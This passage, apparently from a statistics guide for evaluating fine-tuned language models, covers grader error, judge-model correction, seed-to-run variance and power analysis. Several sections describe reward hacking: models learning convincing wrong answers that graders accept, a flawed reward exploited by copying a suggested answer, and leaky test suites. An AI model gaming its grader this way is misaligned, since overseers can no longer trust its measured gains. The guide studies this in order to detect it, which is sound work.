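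A format reward can also lower final performance. In *MEM1* (2025), agents penalised for missing tags learned faster but ended with an exact-match score of 0.466 on a question-answering task, compared with 0.709 for agents rewarded only for the outcome.

The simplest check is to grade the stored answers twice, once strictly and once accepting any clearly stated answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines short training runs in which strict accuracy rose with the training reward while lenient accuracy changed comparatively little.

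### What an imperfect grader does to a gain

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the grader accepts (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). A model whose true score is θ then gets, on average,

measured score = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. The base model's true 0.60 becomes 0.610 and the fine-tuned model's 0.66 becomes 0.661, so a true gain of 6 points shrinks to 5.1. In general,

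measured gain = true gain × (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

and here the factor is 0.85. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same quantity to describe faulty checkers in reinforcement learning on code.

The grader's mistakes also add noise. If it errs independently on the two models' answers, it would mark one model right and the other wrong on about 60 of the 200 questions instead of 48, and the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 3.9 points. The study would need about 350 questions to detect the gain as reliably as it could with 200 and a perfect grader.

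The simple factor applies only if the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers. Fine-tuning may change this, because a model can learn to write wrong answers that sound right, or to phrase right answers in a way the grader marks wrong. In the table, the grader's error rates change only for the fine-tuned model's answers.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | True gain | Measured gain |
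|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 95% | 80% | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 88% | 90% | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 80% | 0 | 4.0 |

In the last row, fine-tuning has produced no new right answers, only more convincing wrong ones.

Such error rates are realistic, even for fixed checks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors persist on the same tasks and always favour the model, so sampling more answers will not average them out. (Errors in the answer key can also lower the highest attainable score.)

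A judge model can be very consistent and still be wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and used a third model to classify their replies. The classifier gave 98.5% of replies the same label on a second pass, and it accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. But it detected only 77% of answers already known to be harmful, although it made no mistakes on the safe ones. The highest rate of harmful advice it measured for a fine-tuned model was 54%. If it missed the same proportion there, the true rate was about 70%.

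Kaplan also had a judge grade replies from 1 to 7. The judge gave the top grade to 97% of the replies from the model fine-tuned only on correct advice, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times, and points out that two samples from one model showed no difference. Because both samples came from the same model, the judge's error rates were bound to be equal, so this check cannot show whether fine-tuning changed them. Even with equal error rates, the measured gain still shrinks by the factor J.

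### Correcting the grader with a human-labelled sample

If people label a random sample of answers, researchers can estimate the grader's error rates and solve the equation for the true score. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing:

corrected score = (measured score + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the invented example, this correction turns 0.610 and 0.661 back into 0.60 and 0.66. It also divides the noise by 0.85, so the standard error of the gain rises from 3.9 to 4.5 points, not counting error in q₀ and q₁. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that include both the noise in the scores and the error in q₀ and q₁.

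A judge's error rates can differ between models, so correcting every model's score with the same rates can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, using two judges. Gemma 3 was better by 4.8 points. The judges' uncorrected scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. All four 95% intervals excluded zero and wrongly favoured Qwen 2.5. One judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's, so no single correction could have suited both.

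Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human score on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score on the rest − judge's score on the labelled sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. On biology, the PPI++ estimates had the right direction but were too large, at 13 to 15 points. On mathematics, the judges were more accurate, and the estimates were within about a point of the true difference of 0.3 points.

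The same formula works for a gain. Suppose people label both models' answers to 50 of the 200 questions and find a gain of 8 points, while the judge's scores give a gain of 6 points on those questions and 4 on the other 150. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 7 points. Under the error rates above, its standard error would be about 5.2 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 labelled questions alone. A sample of this size can reveal a badly biased judge but is too small to confirm a gain of 6 points.

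Fiedler compared two unrelated models, whereas a base model and its fine-tuned version usually write more alike. But training against a judge favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J, and weakening the claim if the judge is poor or treats the models differently.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the training reward, which was based on a judge model's classification of the final screenshot as task success or failure. With separate agents for each operating system, success on three benchmarks was on average 5.1 points higher with corrected rewards than with raw ones. It is unclear why, because within one operating system the correction only subtracts a constant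 and divides by another, which does not change which attempts get higher rewards. The advantage may come from the larger scale of the rewards or from chance differences between training runs. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the judge's error rates may shift as the agent improves, which would make the original correction out of date.

### Training reward, held-out reward and the goal

A rise in reward on the training questions shows that the model does more of what the grader rewards on those questions, which it may have memorised. The size of the rise also depends on when training stops. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored models on the 100 training questions, and the reward rose, peaked and then fell with both evolution strategies and GRPO.

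A gain on held-out questions scored by the same grader is evidence that the improvement extends to new questions. The model may still have learned to exploit the grader, because an exploit may work on new questions too. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a deliberately flawed reward for arithmetic. Every prompt includes an answer suggested by a classmate, which is right 30% of the time, and half of the reward is for agreeing with it. A model that always copies the suggestion gets a reward of at least 0.5 and is right on 30% of questions, whether or not it has seen them.

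To support a claim about the goal itself, researchers need a measure, such as human labels or a more thorough set of tests, that does not share the training grader's faults. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models against deliberately weakened verifiers and also scored every answer with an exact verifier. The paper argues that without the second score, nobody can tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement or a model exploiting the verifier.

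*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a similar design for programming, with a judge model's verdicts as the training reward and real unit tests for validation. Models trained with two different judges reached peak unit-test scores of 0.704 and 0.871. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the difference may be partly luck, but the unit tests put both models on the same scale, which the judges' own rewards would not have done.

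An independent measure also shows where a gain came from. In the invented example with the 0.1 format bonus, held-out reward rises by 14 points, while the share of right answers rises by 6. A study that reports only the rise in reward supports a claim about the combined reward. Readers need the share of right answers to tell whether the model solves more problems.

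## Measure how much repeated training runs differ

The invented study used a single training run, so its 6-point gain describes one particular model. Suppose the team trains twice more, changing only the random seed, and the three fine-tuned models answer 132, 126 and 135 of the 200 questions correctly. Their gains over the base model are 6, 3 and 7.5 points, with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.3.

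Training accounts for only part of that spread. Each model answered each question once, and with an answer variance of 0.09 per question, answer noise alone would spread the scores by √(0.09/200), or 2.1 points. Subtracting 2.1² from 2.3² and taking the square root leaves about 0.9 points of run noise. In a real case from *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), the standard deviation of a single run's result was 0.0142 with four answers per problem and would fall to 0.0053 with infinitely many.

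The base score of 0.60 also has an answer noise of 2.1 points. All three gains subtract this same score, so an error in it shifts them all by the same amount and doesn't change their spread.

### What a training seed changes

Many fine-tuning projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called the adapter. Part of the adapter starts from random values. The seed determines these values, the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the sampled answers.

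In the GRPO runs of *WinDOM* (2026), a project on models that locate items on a computer screen, the seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were selected from a larger set, their order and the sampled answers. Every run started from the same model. Three runs differed by at most 0.9 points on the project's own test and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two others.

When the seed also picks the training data, as it did there, the spread includes variation from which data was picked. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) warns against comparing such spreads directly with those from runs that all use the same data. One of its arms trained on the same 6,145 rows in every run, while another drew 6,145 rows from 13,747 each time.

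Two training runs with the same seed can produce different models because some operations on parallel hardware give slightly different results each time. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) includes these operations among the reasons for treating a recipe's result as a random variable. A small difference between two runs with the same seed therefore doesn't prove there is a bug.

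### What an interval from one model leaves out

The score of run j has three parts:

score = μ + b_j + e

Here μ is the recipe's average score over all possible runs, b_j is how far run j's model is above or below that average, and e is the noise from questions and answers. An interval computed from one model's rewards accounts only for e. It is an interval for μ + b_j, because b_j stays the same however many questions the model answers.

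*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how comparing single training runs can mislead. With one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the test error by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0. The team then retrained with three new seeds, and the apparent benefit disappeared: the average error at every training size was between 3.97% and 4.07%. The original interval was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the two models compared and didn't account for variation between training runs.

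Even the sign of an effect can depend on the run. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reward for accuracy and measured how far its behaviour depended on its reasoning. The three runs gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant within its own run.

In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) renamed a variable in the training code, a change that could not affect the model's performance. They compared one run with the change to one without it, and accepted the change if its run scored better. The change passed in 8 of 20 comparisons. With symmetric noise, a useless change should pass about half the time.

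Variation between training runs was a problem in reinforcement learning long before researchers applied the method to language models. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

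In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught several models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks improving the training data, but no version of the data raised accuracy. They later trained one configuration, a LoRA adapter for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three different seeds, and reported in August 2026 that they wished they had done this first.

The test had 1,000 questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic, and the score was the average over the three subjects. All answers came from greedy decoding (temperature zero), so answer sampling added no noise.

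| Seed | Score | Logic | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Every difference between single runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was smaller than this range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

They call the run noise roughly twice as large as the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points for a benchmark of this size. The two figures are not quite comparable. The standard error for 1,000 right-or-wrong questions at this level of accuracy would be about 1.4 points, so the ±3.4 is probably the half-width of a 95% interval. That would imply a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the run noise would be two and a half times that.

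To detect a difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level with 90% power (a 90% chance of finding it if it exists), each arm needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs, where σ is the run noise. With σ = 4.4, this gives 11 runs per arm for their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

These numbers are much less certain than they look, because they rest on a standard deviation from three runs. If run results follow a normal distribution, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the standard deviation observed over k runs. The 95% interval for the true value, as a multiple of s, is:

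| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the resulting interval for σ as 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, their formula requires between 3 and about 400 runs per arm to detect a 6.3-point effect. The conclusion that single runs are unreliable here still holds, but the figure of 11 runs is too uncertain to plan an experiment around.

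The assumption that run results are normally distributed is also doubtful. Two of the runs gave almost the same result and the third was far lower. The paper interprets this as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, but one failure in three attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 91%. If the team had trained only with seeds 42 and 44, it would have estimated the run noise at 0.14 points.

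Most of the collapse came from logic, where the score was about 19.5 points lower than in the other two runs. Because the overall score averages three subjects, this accounts for 6.5 of the 7.6 points lost. The logic score is itself an average over true, false and undecidable statements. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had begun to answer "unknown" instead, and left the results for the other two kinds unchanged. A drop of that size lowers the overall score by 67.4/9, or about 7.5 points. The lost points therefore probably reflect a change in how the model tends to answer more than a general loss of reasoning ability.

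Other measurements differed little between the runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long, compared with about 1,000 for the base model. Three runs can therefore be enough to support a claim about reasoning length even when they are far too few to support one about accuracy.

One accuracy effect did hold up, because many separately trained models contributed to it. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine that had a second phase with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 pairings, and randomly shuffling the labels would produce a gap this large only about 8 times in 10,000. However, the two groups also used different versions of the training data, which may account for some of the gap. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled labels only within versions,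 just 16 arrangements were possible and the real one ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125.

### Why other studies find less run noise

In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to answer in Nepali written with Latin letters, using three seeds for each model. They scored the answers with chrF++, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 1.0 points, far smaller than the 17 to 19 points gained from fine-tuning.

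In Pant and colleagues' study, run noise was small compared with the gain but larger than question noise, as in the Greek study. They describe the two kinds of noise as the same size because they compared the standard deviation between runs with the full width of a 95% interval, 1.7 to 2.0 points, which corresponds to a standard error of only 0.4 to 0.5. Run noise also affected their comparisons between models. Gemma-2-2B finished 1.6 points behind Qwen2.5-3B, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.0 when they resampled the test questions, but the interval based on the three runs of each model included zero.

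Scoring may explain part of the contrast with the Greek study. Scoring by overlap with a reference gives partial credit, so a small change in a model's behaviour changes the score only a little. When the score depends on parsing a final line or on a three-way choice, the same change can lose many points.

The measured spread also depends on whether failed runs are counted. During another Qwen run with seed 42, validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99. Pant and colleagues disclose that they excluded this run under a rule they wrote after seeing its test scores. They also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, which protects against a run getting worse late in training. The Greek average, by contrast, includes its collapsed run. A standard deviation over successful runs leaves out the risk of failure, so someone who plans to train only once needs the standard deviation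 over all runs.

Some recipes are close to a point where training breaks down, and their results can vary widely between seeds. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports results for Llama-2 fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. With correct training labels, three seeds gave accuracies of 94.0%, 94.5% and 94.5%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the same seeds gave 27.2%, 83.5% and 95.7%. The mean of those last three accuracies is 68.8%, which is more than 14 percentage points away from each of them.

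Variation between runs depends on the training method, even when the model and task stay the same. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three seeds for its own method on one task, and at most 1.6 for two adapter methods. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), three runs with the smallest adapter had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 when all parameters were trainable. A team that measures run noise only in its reference arm may therefore badly misjudge the noise in the other arm.

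Reinforcement-learning studies that average over many benchmarks or answers often report little variation between runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) used six mathematics benchmarks with 32 answers per question, and its GRPO runs had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) averaged 14 benchmarks and found a standard deviation of about 0.3. Averaging reduces the answer noise in each score, but also shrinks the effect of a failure on one benchmark.

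Whether a result is stable across training runs can depend on the metric. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a variant of GRPO with the original on competition mathematics, using three seeds. The difference in single-attempt accuracy changed sign between seeds (−0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points), but the difference in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was positive for all three (+3.4, +4.4 and +2.3 points).

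None of these figures can safely be reused in another setting. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models trained with six seeds, describes its own estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The estimated number of runs needed changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data. The paper recommends measuring run noise again in each setting.

Giving both arms the same seeds sometimes makes the measured gain less variable. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the smaller model's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which varied much less than the spread within each arm would suggest. But *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained both arms with the same 15 seeds and found a correlation of −0.36 between them, so pairing made the interval wider. Pairing by seed is less dependable than pairing by question because a seed that suits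 one recipe may not suit another, while a hard question tends to be hard for both models.

### Which problems improve in every run

Two runs with the same average gain may have improved on different problems. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured how far runs improve on the same problems, using eighteen fine-tuned versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models. Most of the fine-tuned models were public checkpoints from different research groups. Duan sampled 64 answers per problem from each fine-tuned model and usually 256 from each base model, and concentrated on competition problems that the base model solved in fewer than about one in ten attempts.

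The method is called split-half reliability. For the eight independent runs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it works as follows:

1. Divide the runs into two groups of four.
2. Average each problem's gain within each group.
3. Correlate the two lists of averages across problems.
4. Repeat this for every possible division and take the mean correlation, r.

Since r describes groups of four, the Spearman–Brown formula converts it into the reliability of the average over all eight:

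R = 2r/(1 + r)

The square root of R is the noise ceiling, the highest expected correlation between any prediction made before training and the average gains. An r of 0.68 would give R = 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.90, the figure Duan reports.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 5 | 8 |
| Problems | 156 | 249 |
| Share of single-run variance common to all runs | 0.28 | 0.36 |
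| Share from sampling answers | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Remainder, specific to the run | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Noise ceiling with separate base scores | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The high ceiling applies to an average over several runs. In a single run, more than half of the variation in which problems improved was specific to that run, and only about a third was shared by all runs. So the problems that one fine-tuned model newly solves are weak evidence about what another run will solve.

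That remainder does not measure seed noise, because the runs also differed in their training data and algorithms, and Duan did not repeat any one recipe with several seeds. It also concerns single problems, and deviations that are positive on some problems and negative on others largely cancel in the mean gain.

The last row of the table corrects for an error shared by all the runs. Each gain subtracts an estimate of how often the base model solves the problem. If the base model scored low on a problem by chance, every run seems to have improved on it, which makes the runs seem to agree. Duan therefore estimated the base score from a separate set of answers for each side of a comparison, and the ceilings fell to 0.80 and 0.84. Some of that fall may come from noisier base scores, because each separate estimate for the Qwen model used 64 answers instead of 256.

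For the first model, the lower ceiling is probably closer to the truth. The general Spearman–Brown formula, kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives the reliability of an average over k runs when all runs share a fraction ρ of their variance. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability. With ρ = 0.36 and eight runs, it is 0.90, as reported. With ρ = 0.28 and five runs, it is 0.81.

Gains were similar across repeated runs on the same base model, but much less so between base models. On problems that both base models could sometimes solve, their average gains per problem correlated at only 0.25. A team that repeats its training on one base model therefore learns little about which problems the same recipe would help another base model solve.

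### When the budget covers only one run

An interval from a single training run can support the claim that this fine-tuned checkpoint scores higher than the reference model on questions of this kind. This is the claim someone needs when deciding whether to deploy the checkpoint, because users will never interact with models trained from other seeds. Claiming that the training recipe raises the score requires repeated runs of the recipe.

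*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after initial training, makes a similar distinction. It accepts one seed for measuring how fast a system runs, if the team repeats the timing, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy. It also argues that a small spread between prompts within one run can justify using a single seed. This is reasonable for the speed of a finished system but not for a training gain, because the spread between prompts contains no information about b_j.

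If there is money for one extra run, it is often best to repeat an existing arm before trying a new variant. Two runs can reveal large run noise, but similar scores, such as the near-identical Greek scores for seeds 42 and 44, don't prove that the noise is small. Later checkpoints of the same run can't replace a second run because they share its initial values and data order. The team should decide before training what counts as a failed run, and should report every run because publishing only the best one adds bias.

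A control arm can also strengthen single-run evidence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later applied reinforcement learning to one of their Greek models, with one seed per arm. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6% in the three arms with a meaningful reward, but only to 22.1% in an arm with random rewards. A lucky run is unlikely to explain three similar results. But all four arms started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and this share had varied from 3% to 41% between seeds in the earlier training. The results are therefore good evidence that meaningful rewards reduce these errors in this checkpoint, but weaker evidence that they would remove as many from another. Accuracy also rose by about 3.5 points in the three arms with a meaningful reward, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos make no claim about this because the rise is smaller than the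 7.7-point range between seeds.

Very large gains need fewer repeats. Even if the true run noise in the Nepali study were 6.3 times the largest observed standard deviation, or about 6 points, a 17-point gain in a single run would be nearly three standard deviations from zero. In the invented study, multiplying the run noise of 0.9 points by 6.3 gives a worst case of about 5.7 points, nearly as large as the 6-point gain.

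## Decide how many questions, answers and training runs to use

The 6-point gain in the invented study is 1.75 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 that the usual 5% test requires. The team can calculate in advance how large a study must be to give a clear answer.

### Power and the smallest detectable gain

The power of a study is the probability that it finds a statistically significant gain when the true gain has a given size. At the 5% level, a gain is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true gain, so power reaches 80% when the true gain is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This is the smallest detectable gain, or minimum detectable effect.

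With a standard error of 3.4 points, the smallest detectable gain is 9.6 points. If the true gain were 6 points, only about 42% of studies like the invented one would find a significant gain.

A difference can be statistically significant even when the study was too small to detect it reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models that differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 10,042 questions. The p-value is 0.049, but detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

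To find the number of questions N for a true gain δ, with K answers per question, Miller derives

N = 2.8² × (V_q + V_a/K) / δ²

where V_q and V_a are the question and answer variances of the paired difference, estimated earlier as 0.056 and 0.18 for the invented example. For a true gain of 3 points, the formula gives:

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Answers from both models together |
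|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,060 | 4,100 |
| 8 | 685 | 11,000 |
| no limit | 490 | no limit |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions. Kotawala checked such predictions on real results by drawing samples of the prescribed size for three pairs of models. The test detected the difference in 80 to 83% of the draws.

General-purpose power calculators can mislead here. Several of them, including G*Power and R's pwr package, return the number of questions per group for two independent groups. Users may then multiply by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' rewards, to allow for pairing. Kotawala shows that this gives only about half the questions needed, for example 515 instead of 1,028 for models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. It is safer to put the variance of the paired differences straight into the formula. (Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*,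 provides a Python library with a power function.)

### What more questions, answers and runs can reduce

A claim about a training recipe also has to allow for run noise. Suppose a team trains two arms, with R runs in each, and every resulting model answers the same N questions K times. The squared standard error of the mean gain is

SE² = V_q/N + V_qr/(N·R) + V_a/(N·K·R) + V_r/R

Here V_q is only the question variance that all runs share. V_qr is the variance from runs of the same recipe improving on different questions, and a study with one run per arm can't separate it from V_q. V_r is the run variance, which is 2σ² if both arms have run noise σ and σ² if the reference is a fixed base model. With a fixed base model, the third term holds only if that model answers each question K·R times.

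| Term | More questions | More answers | More runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared question variance, V_q/N | reduce it | no effect | no effect |
| Run-specific question variance, V_qr/(N·R) | reduce it | no effect | reduce it |
| Answer variance, V_a/(N·K·R) | reduce it | reduce it | reduce it |
| Run variance, V_r/R | no effect | no effect | reduce it |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for questions, prompt wordings, judge models and repeated answers.

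The last term can make a larger question pool nearly useless. With the run noise of 4.4 points from the Greek reasoning study and three runs in each of two trained arms, the standard error cannot fall below √(2 × 4.4²/3) = 3.6 points, even with unlimited questions. The smallest detectable gain is therefore about 10 points. In practice it would be larger, because the team would have to estimate the run noise from the same six runs.

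*Projected Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Three models trained by the same recipe scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH500, while generating new answers from the same model typically changed its score by only about 0.006 on the larger test sets.

Even modest run noise increases the number of questions needed to detect a small gain. In the invented example, 685 questions with eight answers each are enough to detect a 3-point gain for one particular fine-tuned model. If the claim is about the recipe and the run noise is 0.9 points, you would need about 2,330 questions with a single run, or about 720 with three runs.

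Adding questions while ignoring the other sources of error also makes confidence intervals less reliable. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew. The intervals kept narrowing, but the noise from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by judge models, where part of the error shrinks only with more judges.

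### From a pilot to a written plan

Estimates of the variance parts usually come from a pilot study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing a power analysis before any evaluation, based on a pilot with the planned model, tasks, prompts and evaluation set-up, and adding a safety margin. To estimate all the variance parts, the pilot needs at least two answers per question from each model and two training runs of the same recipe.

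The margin should be generous. Suppose the team treats its first 200 questions as the pilot. The models disagreed on 24% of them, but the true rate could easily be 18% or 30%, so the team could need anywhere from about 1,500 to 2,600 questions, rather than the 2,060 in the table. Run noise is harder to estimate, since a standard deviation from three runs may be several times too small. It can also differ between comparisons within one project. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, which compared different orders of training on two mathematical skills, the smallest detectable gain was 3.1 points for one pair of skills and 14.4 for another.

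A pilot is a poor source for the expected gain. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that preliminary effect sizes are noisy, and that researchers mostly follow up the ones that look exciting, which tend to be too large. It is better to size the study for the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the new recipe. If that gain is 6 points, the study will probably miss a gain of 3. A non-significant result therefore does not mean that the gain is zero, since, as Gelman and Carlin point out, the true effect is often smaller than the effect researchers consider important.

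The next step is to compare costs. Let c_q be the cost of adding a question and c_a the cost of one more graded answer from each model. For a single pair of models, the cheapest number of answers per question is about

K = √( (V_a/V_q) × (c_q/c_a) )

In the invented example, V_a/V_q is 3.2. If a question written by an expert costs 20 times as much as a pair of answers, the best K is 8. If questions cost nothing, one answer to each of 2,060 questions is cheaper than eight answers to each of 685. Once the team has used every available question, only more answers or more training runs can make the estimate more precise.

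Returns from enlarging an evaluation diminish quickly. Messing compared 360 designs for a safety benchmark that originally used 141 items, one prompt wording and one judge. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while the largest design cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

Some methods collect more answers for some questions than for others. *Position* (2025), a paper about grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes asking every question a few times, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to how much each question's answers varied. This reduces answer noise, but a very small first round can bias the scores. Suppose the model solves a question 80% of the time and the first round has two answers. If both are right, the question gets no more answers and keeps a score of 1. Even with unlimited further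 answers whenever the first two differ, the question's average score would be about 0.90 instead of 0.80. A larger first round reduces this bias.

Before the full run, the team should write down the main outcome (which reward, on which pool, for which checkpoint), the values of N, K and R, and the stopping rule. Without a stopping rule, the team may be tempted to test after every batch of questions and stop at the first significant result. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, a recipe that has no effect would pass at least one of them about 14% of the time. Some statistical methods allow a team to stop at any time, but they require stronger evidence. For the largest test set that Kotawala examined, these methods roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

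Writing predictions down also makes failures visible. *The Free-Recipe Limit* registered 26 claims in advance and reported that 18 were supported, 5 failed, 1 had mixed results and 2 remained untested.

### Why significant gains from small studies are too large

A study with low power usually misses a real gain. When it does find one, the estimate is probably too high, because only an overestimate can reach significance. Suppose the true gain is 3 points and the standard error is 3.4. A positive estimate has to be at least 6.7 points to be significant, so every significant positive estimate is more than twice the true gain.

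Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. For a true gain of 3 points, the invented example gives:

| Questions | Answers each | Standard error | Power | Average significant result | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.4 | 14% | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 8 | 2.0 | 33% | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 685 | 8 | 1.1 | 80% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

This happens even if the team runs one test and reports whatever it finds, as long as readers pay attention only to significant results.

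The exaggeration can make the next study too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes this happening in medicine, where researchers use an inflated first result to plan a confirmatory trial, which then fails. In the invented example, a team that believed the gain was 8.4 points would calculate that about 260 questions were enough to confirm it. If the true gain is 3 points, a follow-up of that size has 17% power.

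The ratio depends on a guess about the true gain, so dividing a published gain by 2.8 is not a reliable correction. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has said he would not use the method in practice, although the 2014 paper recommends it. The calculation is still a useful warning when planning a study. For finished studies, an alternative is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the results of earlier experiments. If true gains from similar recipes centre on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, an observed gain of 8.4 points with a standard error of 3.4 shrinks to about 3.7. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cautions that shrinkage only partly corrects the exaggeration and can worsen it if the prior is badly chosen.

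*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language processing and warned that statistically significant improvements from small samples would probably exaggerate or even reverse the true effect. Recent surveys still find tests that are too small for the comparisons people make with them. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons on an older public leaderboard and found that 11 had too few questions for 80% power at the observed gap, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that eight safety test suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model in an ordinary two-sided test.

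### When an adequate study costs too much

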